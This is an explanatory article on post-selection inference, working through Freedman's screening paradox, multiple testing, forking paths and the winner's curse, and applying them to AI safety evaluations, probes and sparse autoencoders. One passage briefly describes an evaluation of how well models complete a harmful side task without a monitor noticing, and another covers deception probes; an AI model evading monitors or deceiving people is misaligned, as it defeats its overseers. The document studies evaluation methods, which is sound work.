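# Freedman's Screening Result and Post-Selection Inference in AI Safety Evaluation

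## What a p-value promises and what AI evaluators search

Post-selection inference is the branch of statistics that deals with questions an analyst chose after looking at the data. Ordinary significance tests assume the analyst chose the question before seeing the data. Freedman's 1983 result on screening noise variables is a classic demonstration of how misleading a standard test can be when that assumption fails, and statisticians have since developed methods that account for the selection.

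AI safety evaluators routinely choose which hypothesis to test after seeing the data, and they examine far more results than they report. Developers and outside testers give a language model thousands of prompts and score its answers for harm. Interpretability researchers look for warning signs in the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

### One comparison, fixed in advance

Suppose a developer knows from long experience that its current model gives a harmful answer to 10% of a certain kind of request. Before releasing a new model, the developer tests it on 900 fresh requests of that kind and counts 111 harmful answers, or 12.3%. (The figures are invented.) The new model may be worse, or the developer may have drawn an unlucky batch.

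The *null hypothesis* is the claim a test tries to reject, usually that there is no effect or no difference. Here it is the claim that the new model's true rate is also 10%. If that is so, the count should land near 90, with a standard deviation of √(900 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9. A *test statistic* boils the data down to one number that measures their distance from what the null hypothesis predicts:

z = (111 − 90) / 9 ≈ 2.33

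The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Under the null hypothesis, z closely follows the normal curve and is at least 2.33 away from zero in either direction about 2% of the time, so p ≈ 0.02. Many researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is 0.05 or less, which here means a count of at least 108 or at most 72. A *false positive* is the rejection of a true null hypothesis.

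The developer can run the same test against other possible true rates, such as 11%, 14% or 20%, and keep every rate that the test does not reject at the 0.05 level. For 111 harmful answers out of 900, these rates run from about 10.3% to 14.6%, which is a 95% *confidence interval*. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) build the interval this way in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They also note that the statistician Jerzy Neyman designed such intervals so that, over a long run of valid applications, 95% of them contain the true value. That long-run share is the interval's *coverage*.

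Both numbers are easy to misread. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that the two models are equally harmful, because the calculation assumes that they are. Nor does a small p-value imply a large effect. Wasserstein and Lazar point out in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance, that even a tiny difference can produce a small p-value if the sample is big enough, and evaluators can easily run many prompts. Readers interpret confidence intervals somewhat better, but a systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that a high proportion of respondents still overstate how certain it is that a given interval contains the true value.

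What the test does guarantee is quite narrow. A p-value depends on the data, so it is itself a random number, and it would come out differently with another 900 requests. Pick any level u between 0 and 1, and let t be the distance from zero that the test statistic reaches with probability u when the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is at or below u exactly when the statistic reaches t. Hence, under a true null hypothesis,

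Pr(p ≤ u) = u

In other words, the p-value is uniformly distributed, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of cases, below 0.01 in 1%, and between 0.80 and 0.85 just as often as between 0 and 0.05. For counts, which move in whole steps, the equation holds only approximately. This distribution is all that a p-value guarantees. A developer who rejects at 0.05 will raise a false alarm in one out of twenty comparisons where nothing has changed.

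The promise also depends on how the analysis was chosen. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind its calculation at once, including the assumption that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analysis to present. The 2% figure in the invented case describes a developer who repeats the exercise many times and computes z for the same kind of request each time. Suppose the developer had instead looked at 20 kinds of request and computed z for whichever looked worst. A repetition would probably make a different kind look worst, and the reported z would always be the largest of 20. The largest of 20 follows a curve shifted well to the right of the normal curve, which describes a single z chosen beforehand.

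### Twenty comparisons, or a hundred

How much the search costs is easy to work out when the tests are independent and every null hypothesis is true. One test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. All m tests avoid one with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. So the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

Statisticians call this chance the *family-wise error rate*, where the "family" is the set of tests. The table shows this rate for three search sizes, along with the expected number of false positives and the median of the smallest p-value in the set.

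| Independent tests, all nulls true | At least one p ≤ 0.05 | Expected number with p ≤ 0.05 | Median of the smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 | 0.007 |

An analyst who runs 100 tests on pure noise will therefore almost certainly find at least one "significant" result, and half the time the smallest p-value will be below 0.007.

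The last column follows from the same argument. The smallest of m p-values exceeds u only if all of them do, which happens with probability (1 − u)^m. So

Pr(smallest p ≤ u) = 1 − (1 − u)^m

and for any m above 1 this is larger than u. A p-value has to fall at or below u with probability no greater than u when the null hypothesis is true, because that is what makes it usable as an error rate. The smallest of several p-values fails the requirement, so it is not itself a p-value, even though it was one before the analyst singled it out. Take the developer's 0.02 again. As the result of the only test, it is a one-in-fifty event under the null hypothesis. As the smallest of 20, a value that low or lower turns up about a third of the time, and as the smallest of 100, in 87% of cases.

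The tests in a real evaluation are rarely independent, because slices overlap and several metrics may score the same answers. If two tests always agree, the second adds no new chance of error. The formula can therefore overstate the overall chance of error when results are positively correlated, but it is still a guide to the size of the problem.

An analyst who looks over a bar chart of 100 rates and tests only the tallest bar has computed a single p-value, but has still picked the largest of 100 rates. Wasserstein and Lazar warn that choosing what to present based on the results compromises the interpretation if readers aren't told about the choice. When analysts run many analyses and publish only those that pass a threshold, Wasserstein and Lazar call the published p-values "essentially uninterpretable". They ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value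 they computed.

*Inference conditional on selection*, a review of the field by Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), uses the common name "double dipping" for choosing a question and answering it with the same data, and traces the worry back to a 1949 remark by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. It also quotes the statistician John Tukey, who warned in 1969 that it is an obvious mistake to concentrate on confirmation and neglect exploration. Tukey's warning seems especially strong for safety work, because an evaluator who tested only for dangers listed beforehand would miss any that nobody had thought to list. Evaluators have to keep searching, but they run into trouble when they interpret the results with a tool built for a single question.

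### What there is to search in an evaluation suite

A *slice* is a subset of evaluation items or users, such as one language, topic or prompt style, that an evaluator scores separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, which makes 112 slices, one for each combination. Anthropic ran the requests with and without the instructions that its consumer product adds, and compared the new model with four earlier ones in one configuration and three in the other. An evaluator looking for slices where the new model got worse could therefore make 784 comparisons from this one evaluation. At the 0.05 level, about 39 of them would come out significant even if no rate had changed.

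The published table gives only pooled rates. Without the added instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests (± 0.73 points), against 96.34% (± 0.16) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. This is a useful and unobjectionable description of where the failures occurred. But a p-value for the illegal-substances slice alone, computed after someone had noticed that the slice stood out, would not mean the same thing as a p-value for the pooled rate.

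Evaluators can also search over metrics. In the same system card, Anthropic describes an automated audit in which one model probes another in about 4,100 sessions, using about 2,100 scenario descriptions. A third model scores every session on several dozen dimensions, including some that are unlikely to apply to the scenario. Anthropic considers the scores valuable mainly for comparing models, and each added dimension is another comparison in which two models might differ by luck.

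Model versions add more possible comparisons. Developers save snapshots of a model throughout training, and an evaluator could test any of them. Anthropic removes much of that freedom by using the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that technical reports usually present scores for several models at once, while the common standard error formulas suit a comparison of two. K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so five models give ten comparisons for each metric on each slice.

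Evaluators also search over the wording of prompts. To see how well a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Anthropic used an automated procedure to look for the most effective instructions, ran every model with every prompt found, and reported the highest-scoring run for each model and condition. This search was open and deliberate, since the aim was to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. But the reported score is a maximum, so it does not follow the same distribution as the score of a prompt fixed beforehand.

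A study from outside safety work shows how many of a search's significant results can disappear after correction for multiple comparisons. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) tested how twelve properties of a prompt relate to performance on five groups of reasoning tasks, for a total of 60 tests. Eleven had p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about three. Two remained significant after correction for all 60 comparisons. Gong and Wen labelled those two confirmatory and the other patterns exploratory, and they published the count of 60, which readers need to interpret the eleven.

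### What there is to search inside a model

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from those activations. To build a probe for deception, a researcher collects activations from deceptive and honest examples and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. The simplest method is to subtract the average activation of the honest examples from that of the deceptive ones. The probe then scores new text by how far the text's activations lie along that direction.

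Even a simple probe comes in many versions. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes on a model with 32 layers. They compared two ways of finding the direction and three ways of combining token scores, which gave five workable probes, and chose the detection layer by its score. Five probes at 32 layers make 160 possible detectors for each behaviour, even if not all of them are fitted. Bajwa and Poesio guard against part of this selection problem by basing their conclusions on test sets of a different kind from the training data.

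Researchers choose a property before training a probe, but they don't need to do so for a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). An SAE is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sparse combination of thousands of *features*, which are directions or units in the activations that researchers take to stand for concepts. Researchers use SAEs because models appear to store more concepts than they have neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The SAE encodes a list of activations x into a much longer list f(x), then rebuilds x from it. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the number of nonzero entries in f(x). Ideally, each nonzero entry responds to one recognisable thing. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page compares a feature to a detector that lights up for a specific concept.

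In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers. Their larger dictionaries hold about 65,000 features each, or about 5.5 million in total. If a researcher tested all of them for a link with some dangerous behaviour, and none had any, more than 270,000 would still pass at the 0.05 level. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes a release that covers every layer and sublayer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

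Researchers often search such dictionaries without computing a p-value. To find features responsible for refusing a request, He and colleagues took one example, a question about hacking that the model answered with an apology, and ranked features by how often and how strongly they were active on the words of the refusal. They then tested the top candidates by switching them on and checking whether the model refused. Because the ranking selects from thousands of features, any statistic later reported for the top feature is affected by that selection.

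An evaluator may find one slice with an alarming rate of harmful answers, or one feature that seems to track deception, and report it with p = 0.003. What does that p-value mean if the evaluator examined many slices or features?

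## Freedman's 1983 result on screening noise variables

In *A note on screening regression equations* (1983), David Freedman, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, considered a researcher who starts with many possible explanations for an outcome, uses the data to throw out the weak ones, and then tests the rest on the same data. Freedman applied this procedure to pure noise, using linear regression and its two standard tests, and got an equation that looked like a solid finding.

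### Linear regression, t and F

A linear regression describes an outcome Y as a weighted sum of p explanatory variables plus random error:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ + error

Each *coefficient* β is the change in Y that goes with a one-unit change in its variable while the others stay fixed. In an evaluation, Y might be a harm score for each answer, and the X's might be properties of the prompt, such as its length or whether it is in Thai. The usual method, least squares, finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors.

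*R-squared*, or R², is the share of the variation in Y that the fitted equation accounts for. It runs from 0 to 1. The *t statistic* of a variable is its estimated coefficient divided by that estimate's standard error. If the true coefficient is zero and there are plenty of data, t closely follows the normal curve, so a value beyond about ±2 has a p-value below 0.05.

The *F statistic* tests all the variables at once. Its null hypothesis is that every coefficient except the constant β₀ is zero. With n observations,

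F = (R² / p) / ((1 − R²) / (n − p − 1))

This fraction divides the explained variation per variable by the leftover variation per *degree of freedom*, which is roughly an observation that the fit has not used up. A variable unrelated to Y still matches some of Y's variation by chance, and on average it absorbs as much variation as one degree of freedom's worth of noise. F therefore tends to be near 1 when the null hypothesis is true, and researchers read a value well above 1 as evidence of a real relationship.

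### Fifty columns of noise

Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent draws from the standard normal distribution. He treated the last column as the outcome and the other 50 as explanatory variables. Because the columns were unrelated, every null hypothesis was true.

He then regressed the outcome on all 50 variables. In a second pass, he kept only the variables with p-values below 0.25 and ran the regression again on the same 100 rows.

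Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, describes screening of this kind as common in sociology, where a list of 50 candidate variables was not unusual. Raftery also repeated Freedman's experiment once. The first pass gave an R² of 0.60, but the F test was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09). Twenty-one variables passed the screen. In the second pass, R² fell to 0.50 and the p-value of the F test fell to 0.00001. Fourteen of the 21 variables were now significant at the 5% level, and six at the 1% level.

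This draw was fairly extreme, since on average only 12 or 13 of 50 noise variables should pass a 25% screen. But Raftery reports that Freedman's results were similar, and quotes his comment that the second pass seems to show a definite relationship "between noise and noise". The usual diagnostic checks don't help. Raftery looked for outliers, curvature and other signs of a bad model and found none, because the noise satisfied every assumption of the regression. The only problem was that 29 variables had been discarded, which a printout of the second pass doesn't show.

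### Where the second-pass F comes from

Freedman also derived what happens as the numbers of observations and variables grow together. The algebra is easiest when the explanatory variables are exactly uncorrelated in the sample, because dropping one of them then leaves the coefficients of the others unchanged. Let

- r be the ratio of variables to observations, p/n
- a be the screening level, here 0.25
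- c be the two-sided normal cutoff for that level, here about 1.15
- φ be the height of the normal curve, so that φ(c) ≈ 0.206

If Y is centred on zero and measured in units that make the noise variance 1, its total sum of squares is about n. When the variables are uncorrelated, each variable j accounts for a separate piece of this total, of size zⱼ², where zⱼ is the variable's t statistic computed with the true noise level. Under the null hypothesis, the z's are independent and standard normal, so each z² averages 1.

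In the first pass, the p variables explain about p of the total sum of squares, which is about n, so R² tends to p/n = r. The residual sum of squares is about n − p on about n − p degrees of freedom, or about 1 per degree of freedom. The explained sum of squares is also about 1 per variable, so F tends to 1.

For normal noise, the limit of R² does not depend on the variables being uncorrelated. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that R² in this case exactly follows a beta distribution. With 100 observations, 50 noise variables and a constant, its mean is 50/99, or about 0.505, and its standard deviation is about 0.07. A researcher should therefore expect an R² of about one half from noise alone. Unlike R² on its own, the F test takes this into account.

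Now apply the screen. A variable survives if its z is beyond ±c, which happens with probability a, so about ap variables survive. They are the ones with the largest z², and what matters is how much of the explained variation they take with them. Averaging z² over all the variables, and counting zero for those that fail the screen, gives

g = 2 ∫ z²φ(z) dz, integrated from c to infinity

Since the slope of φ(z) is −zφ(z), integration by parts turns this into

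g = a + 2cφ(c)

For a = 0.25, this is 0.25 + 0.47, or about 0.72. The quarter of the variables that fit best by chance therefore accounts for about 72% of the fit from all 50.

In the second pass the survivors account for pg out of n, so R² tends to rg. Per surviving variable that is pg/(pa) = g/a. The leftover variation is n(1 − rg), spread over n(1 − ar) degrees of freedom. Dividing one by the other gives

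F → (g/a) × (1 − ar) / (1 − rg)

With r = 0.5 and a = 0.25, R² is 0.36 and F is 4.0. For a regression with 12 variables and 100 observations, an F of about 1.9 is significant at the 5% level, and 4.0 has a p-value below 0.001. F has quadrupled because the screen removed three quarters of the variables but lowered R² by only a little over a quarter.

The two factors in the formula represent different errors. The factor g/a, about 2.9, is the average squared z among the variables that survive screening. For unscreened noise variables, that average would be 1. The other factor, about 1.37, comes from refitting. The second regression has about 12 variables, and that many unscreened noise variables would explain about 12% of the variation in Y. These explain 36% because screening kept the ones out of 50 that happened to fit Y best. Too little variation is left over, so the regression estimates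 the noise variance at 0.73 when it is really 1.

That mistake raises every t statistic by about 17%, because the survivors' standard errors shrink while their coefficients stay the same. A survivor with a z of 1.67 therefore passes the 5% test, which should require 1.96. In the large-sample limit, 38% of the survivors look significant at the 5% level.

### More data shrinks the effect and leaves the test broken

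To check whether 100 observations are simply too few for 50 variables, we can keep the number of variables in the formulas at 50 and increase the number of observations.

| Observations for 50 noise variables | r | First-pass R² | Second-pass R² | Second-pass F | Survivors with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 4.0 | 38% |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 3.3 | 27% |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.0 | 22% |
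| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 2.9 | 20% |

As r goes to 0, so does R², and a reader who looks at the size of the effect will see that the equation explains almost nothing. But F falls only to g/a, or about 2.9. With 12 variables and thousands of observations, an F above about 1.8 is significant at the 5% level. Among the surviving variables, the share with p < 0.05 approaches 0.05/0.25 = 20%, four times the nominal rate.

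The reason is that more data shrinks a noise variable's estimated coefficient and its standard error in the same proportion. Their ratio, the t statistic, therefore has the same distribution with 5,000 observations as with 500. The screen still selects noise variables with extreme t statistics, and the refitted regression tests them as if they had not been selected that way. A large sample makes large false effects less likely, but not false effects with small p-values.

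### How well simulations match the theory

Freedman's simulation used only ten repetitions. In 2017 a blogger named Alexej ran 1,000 for the post *Freedman's paradox*. The first-pass results matched the theory. R² averaged 0.500, F averaged 1.05, and the p-value of the F test averaged 0.502, as expected for a p-value spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second pass, R² averaged 0.309, F averaged 3.28, and the p-value averaged 0.011.

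So the typical second pass on pure noise is well past the threshold for "significant", though its R² of 0.309 and F of 3.28 are below the 0.36 and 4.0 that the formulas give.

The shortfall comes from chance correlations among the explanatory variables. The formulas above assume that the variables are exactly uncorrelated in the sample, but independent random draws never quite are. Any two columns typically have a correlation of around 0.1, positive or negative. This is negligible for a single pair, but each column overlaps with 49 others. By the same result for R² as before, regressing any one of the 50 columns on the other 49 gives an R² of about 49/99, or one half, even though all of them are noise. According to a theorem in *Linear Model and Extensions*, this overlap multiplies the variance of a coefficient by 1/(1 − R²), where R² comes from regressing that coefficient's variable on the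 others, so here the variance roughly doubles.

Overlap among the variables weakens the effect of the screen. In the first pass, a variable's t statistic reflects only the part of its variation that does not overlap with the other 49, which is about half. The screen removes about 37 variables and most of the overlap with them, so the second pass estimates the coefficient from nearly all of the variable's variation. The researcher selected the variable for a chance correlation with the outcome in the non-overlapping half, and the other half, which played no part in the selection, dilutes that correlation.

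*Linear Model and Extensions* also reports 1,000 repetitions of Freedman's design, with a second-pass R² of around 0.37. This is close to the value for uncorrelated variables and well above Alexej's 0.309. Chance could not produce a gap that wide over 1,000 repetitions, so the two programs probably differ in some detail. Both still produce second-pass p-values that are far from uniform, which is the result that matters here.

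When the variables are uncorrelated, an analyst can screen them and still run tests with the correct error rate by using a cutoff that accounts for the screening. The survivors' z values follow a normal curve with its middle cut out. To reject 5% of the noise variables that pass a 25% screen, the analyst needs a cutoff that only 5% × 25% = 1.25% of all noise variables would exceed. That cutoff is 2.50 instead of 1.96, with the z values computed using the noise level from the first pass. The F statistic needs a new reference curve for the same reason.

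No such simple cutoff exists when variables are correlated, and analysts have long used simulation instead. They run the entire procedure, including the screening, on artificial noise many times and count how often it performs as well as it did on the real data. Lanzante (1984) reviewed these Monte Carlo tests for climate research in *Strategies for assessing skill and significance of screening regression models*, but the paper's new results were limited to predictors that were independent of each other.

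### Stepwise selection

Many researchers screen with *stepwise regression*, which adds the variable with the smallest p-value, refits, and repeats until no remaining variable passes a threshold. Some versions also remove variables whose p-values have risen. Raftery tried it on the same noise and got an equation with four variables and an R² of 0.18. All four were significant at the 5% level and two at the 1% level. This model is smaller than the 21-variable one and probably more believable, but its variables are still noise.

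L. S. Freedman (not David Freedman), Pee and Midthune (1992) also studied the understated noise variance, in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*. If every variable is noise, the probability of selecting a given variable and finding it significant at level α should equal α. They found that the actual probability can be very different, and that this becomes a practical concern once there is more than one variable for every four observations. The problem is worse in logistic regression, which is used for yes-or-no outcomes and which an evaluator would normally use to model whether an answer is harmful.

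In *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010) studied how stepwise selection affects confidence intervals. They ran stepwise regression on 10,000 simulated datasets, each with 40 observations and 20 noise variables, the same ratio as in Freedman's design. Their entry threshold was p ≤ 0.15, the default in a widely used statistics package. Each time the procedure selected a variable, they computed an ordinary 95% confidence interval for its coefficient. These intervals contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time.

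The entry threshold of 0.15 explains part of the low coverage. An ordinary 95% interval contains zero exactly when the p-value is above 0.05. If the survivors' p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 0.15, two thirds would be above 0.05, and coverage would be 67%. The further drop to 41.9% presumably comes from searching for the best variable at each step and from the shrunken noise estimate. Lukacs and colleagues point out that coverage would be 0% with a stricter entry threshold of 0.05, because a noise variable could enter only when its interval excluded zero, the true value.

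Lukacs and colleagues also tested stepwise regression on one variable with a weak but real effect, a true slope of 0.05, and seven noise variables. When the procedure selected the real variable, its estimated slope averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value. This is an example of the *winner's curse*, the tendency of selected estimates to overstate the true value. The procedure selected the variable only when the data happened to exaggerate its effect, and Lukacs and colleagues stress that it did not select the variable too often.

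### Averaging over models

As a remedy, Lukacs and colleagues propose *model averaging*, which combines estimates from many models instead of choosing one. Models that fit better for their size get more weight. With 20 variables, each either in or out, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible models, and the researchers fitted all of them to each of 1,000 datasets.

Each model gets a score, AICc, which is lower for a better fit and higher for more parameters. If Δⱼ is the gap between model j's score and the best score, the weight of model j is

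wⱼ = exp(−Δⱼ/2) / Σ exp(−Δᵢ/2)

where the sum runs over all the models. The averaged coefficient of a variable is the weighted sum of its estimates, and models that leave the variable out contribute a zero. These zeros pull weakly supported coefficients towards zero. The standard error includes the disagreement between models as well as the uncertainty within each.

For the 20 noise variables, the averaged intervals covered zero between 94.4% and 97.2% of the time, close to the intended 95%. For the weak real effect, the averaged slope had a mean of 0.031. This is below the true value of 0.05 but much closer to it than the stepwise estimate, which was too large. Relative to its standard error, the bias was 0.119, compared with 0.645 for the stepwise estimate.

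The comparison makes model averaging look somewhat better than it should, because Lukacs and colleagues computed stepwise coverage only over the datasets in which the procedure selected the variable, but computed averaged coverage over all datasets. Averaging removes the need to choose a model, but it doesn't prevent selective reporting. If an analyst reported only the variables whose averaged intervals excluded zero, every reported interval for a noise variable would be wrong, as with stepwise selection at a 0.05 threshold.

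An all-noise test also favours a method that pulls estimates towards zero. Lukacs and colleagues say they meant it as an extreme case, and cite other work on how well model averaging performs when there are real effects. They also advise against fitting every possible model in actual research, and recommend drawing up a short list of plausible models from theory and earlier studies. That is good advice where such studies exist, but it is less useful to someone looking for a failure that nobody has thought of yet.

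A more basic objection is that the averaged coefficient may have no clear meaning. Banner and Higgs (2017), in *Considerations for assessing model averaging of regression coefficients*, point out that statisticians developed the method to improve predictions. A prediction of tomorrow's temperature means the same thing whichever model it comes from, but the meaning of a regression coefficient depends on the model, because it describes the effect of one variable with the model's other variables held fixed. Suppose long prompts tend to contain more separate requests. In a model that includes the number of requests, the coefficient of prompt length measures the effect of length for a fixed number of requests. In a model that leaves that number out, the coefficient can also pick up the effect of the extra requests. The average of the two may measure neither. Lukacs and colleagues acknowledge the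 issue and reply that it does not arise in their case because their noise variables are unrelated to one another, but it usually will arise in real data. Banner and Higgs don't reject averaging outright, and recommend judging case by case whether it suits the research question.

### Separating the ingredients

Freedman's example combines many variables, a screening step and a refit. Few AI evaluations have all three to the same degree, so it helps to know what each one does.

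Having many variables relative to the number of observations is enough to produce the R² of 0.5 in the first pass. It appears before any variables are selected, and it shrinks toward zero as observations are added while the number of variables stays fixed.

Refitting shrinks the noise estimate, but only when there are many variables relative to the number of observations. An analyst who screened Freedman's 50 variables and reported the survivors' original t statistics, without refitting, would still have the correct noise level. About 20% of the survivors would have p-values below 0.05, compared with 38% after a refit. With 5,000 observations, the refit barely changes the t statistics or F.

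Selection alone is enough to cause the rest of the problem. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (McGough, Witten and Kessler, 2025) gives a minimal example, in which an analyst runs a regression with a single noise variable and reports the result only if it is significant. The error rate among reported results is 100%, even though there is only one variable and the analyst never refits the model.

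Selection alone is also enough to produce the exaggerated slope in the simulation by Lukacs and colleagues. With 40 observations, the standard error of the slope is about 0.16, so an estimate has to be beyond roughly ±0.23 to reach p ≤ 0.15. If the estimates are normally distributed around the true slope of 0.05, those beyond these limits average 0.168, the same as in the full stepwise simulation. Nearly a quarter of the estimates beyond the limits have the wrong sign.

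Testing all the variables together before screening them would partly control selection in Freedman's design. The first-pass F test is valid, so a researcher who went on to the second pass only when that test was significant at the 5% level would stop at the first pass in 95% of noise datasets. McGough and colleagues trace the advice to run a preliminary test to Ronald Fisher's 1935 book on experiments, and found that medical papers still follow it routinely. But the preliminary test is itself a form of selection. In the 5% of noise datasets that pass it, the individual coefficients are unusually large as a group, and their ordinary p-values are too small. McGough and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 10 variables and 100 observations. They also found that a standard correction for the number of coefficients tested does not fix the problem, because it doesn't account for the datasets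 that the preliminary test has filtered out.

An evaluator who compares 112 slices using tens of thousands of model answers has a ratio of variables to observations close to zero. R² will not be misleading and the noise estimate will be accurate, but the p-values for the worst-looking slices will still be far too small. A researcher who screens 65,000 features on a few hundred examples and refits a probe on the selected features is much worse off than the one Freedman imagined, with hundreds of variables per observation instead of one for every two observations.

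## What selection does to an estimate and which guarantee can replace the lost one

Freedman's analyst searched openly and by a fixed rule. Evaluators often select in less orderly ways, and the damage to an estimate depends on how they select.

### Four ways to lose an error rate

An evaluator who compares a new model with an old one on 112 slices and publishes all 112 results is doing plain multiple testing. Each p-value and interval keeps its own guarantee, and a reader who knows there were 112 comparisons can allow for the five or six significant results expected by chance alone.

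Suppose the evaluator publishes only the slice with the biggest increase. The reader no longer sees the other 111 results, and the published number is also likely to be too big. If the evaluator picked Thai because it showed the largest rise in harmful answers, a reported rise of four points is probably an exaggeration, even if no significance test was involved. Publishing everything doesn't fully solve this. Dzemski, Okui and Wang (2025), in *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing*, point out that full reporting leaves readers to summarise the results, and they face the same selection problem when they pick out the striking ones.

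An evaluator who runs only one test can still go wrong if the choice of test depended on the data. Gelman and Loken (2013) call this the "garden of forking paths". Write y for the data and φ for the analysis choices, such as which items to exclude and which groups to compare. If the analyst fixes these choices beforehand, the test statistic is T(y; φ). An analyst who goes fishing computes T for many versions of φ and reports the best result. An analyst whose choices depend on the data computes T only once, but the statistic is T(y; φ(y)), because different data would have led to different choices.

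Their example is a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a maths test when the questions are about health care, and Republicans to do better when the questions are about the military. The effect might show up only among men, which would make sense if men are more ideological, or only among women, which would make sense if women are more sensitive to context. Each pattern fits the theory but calls for a different test. The researcher sees only one dataset, so the test that fits it looks like the only natural one.

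Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise a study for tests that nobody ran, because a p-value is already a claim about data that nobody saw and so depends on what the researcher would have done with those data. They point to two studies of the menstrual cycle published in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 with all other days and reported an overall effect. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and reported opposite effects in single and married women. This evidence is circumstantial, since it proves that the choices were open but not that either team would have chosen differently with other data.

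Forking paths are easy to confuse with ordinary multiple testing. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018), Michael Wiebe, an economics student, told Gelman that the maths example looked to him like a researcher running many regressions and reporting the significant ones. The difference matters for disclosure, because a researcher on a forking path can truthfully report running one test, whereas someone who ran forty and picked out the significant results should report all forty.

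The fourth way is to test the data repeatedly as they accumulate and stop when the result is significant. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated a researcher who starts with 10 observations in each of two groups, tests after adding each new observation per group, and stops at 50 per group if nothing is significant by then. When there is no real effect, this researcher still gets a significant result 22.1% of the time. Testing after every 20 new observations per group instead lowers the rate to 12.7%. The temptation to keep sampling is probably greater in AI evaluation than in psychology, because sampling another hundred answers from a model takes minutes.

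### How far undisclosed flexibility can go

Simmons and colleagues also simulated several kinds of flexibility together. For each row in the table below, they drew 15,000 samples of pure noise and counted a false positive whenever at least one of the permitted analyses gave p < 0.05. The simulations started with two groups of 20.

| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| A. Use either of two correlated outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
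| B. Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C. Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A stricter threshold helps less than one might hope. With all four freedoms, 21.5% of the samples gave a result with p < 0.01.

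Evaluators have an equivalent of each of these freedoms. They can score answers with two rubrics, sample more answers, adjust for prompt length, or leave out one of three system prompts. The table applies directly to an analyst who runs every available analysis. Its figures are upper limits for an analyst on a forking path, who runs only one of them, because that one test can be significant only if at least one of the available tests is.

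Simmons and colleagues showed that this can happen with real data from real people. They had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a neutral song. In a standard test that adjusted for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger according to their birth dates (p = 0.040).

Simmons and colleagues ask researchers to fix the stopping rule in advance, list every variable and condition, and also report the results without any exclusions or control variables. These rules let a reader see how much room the researchers had to choose, but they don't make the published p-value valid again.

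### The winner's curse

Reporting the largest estimate is the easiest of the four cases to analyse exactly. Suppose there are n candidates with true values μ₁, …, μₙ, and the data give an estimate of each:

Yₖ = μₖ + εₖ

The errors εₖ are independent and average zero. Let k̂ be the index of the largest estimate, and let b be the candidate with the largest true value. In every dataset, the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for b. Taking averages gives

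E[Y_k̂] ≥ E[Y_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_k̂]

so the winner's error, Y_k̂ − μ_k̂, averages at least zero. It averages more than zero whenever there is real doubt about who will win. This is the winner's curse that inflated the slopes in the stepwise simulations by Lukacs and colleagues. Each candidate's own estimate is unbiased as long as the analyst reports it regardless of the outcome. But candidate k wins only when εₖ is big enough to lift Yₖ above all the others, so winning filters out the datasets in which its error was low.

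The exaggeration grows with the number of candidates. If all true values are equal and the errors are normal, the larger of two estimates exceeds its true value by 0.56 standard errors on average. The largest of 100 exceeds it by 2.5, and the largest of 65,000, the size of a large sparse autoencoder's dictionary, by about 4.3. An evaluator who tests 100 unchanged slices with a standard error of one percentage point should therefore expect the worst of them to look 2.5 points worse than it is.

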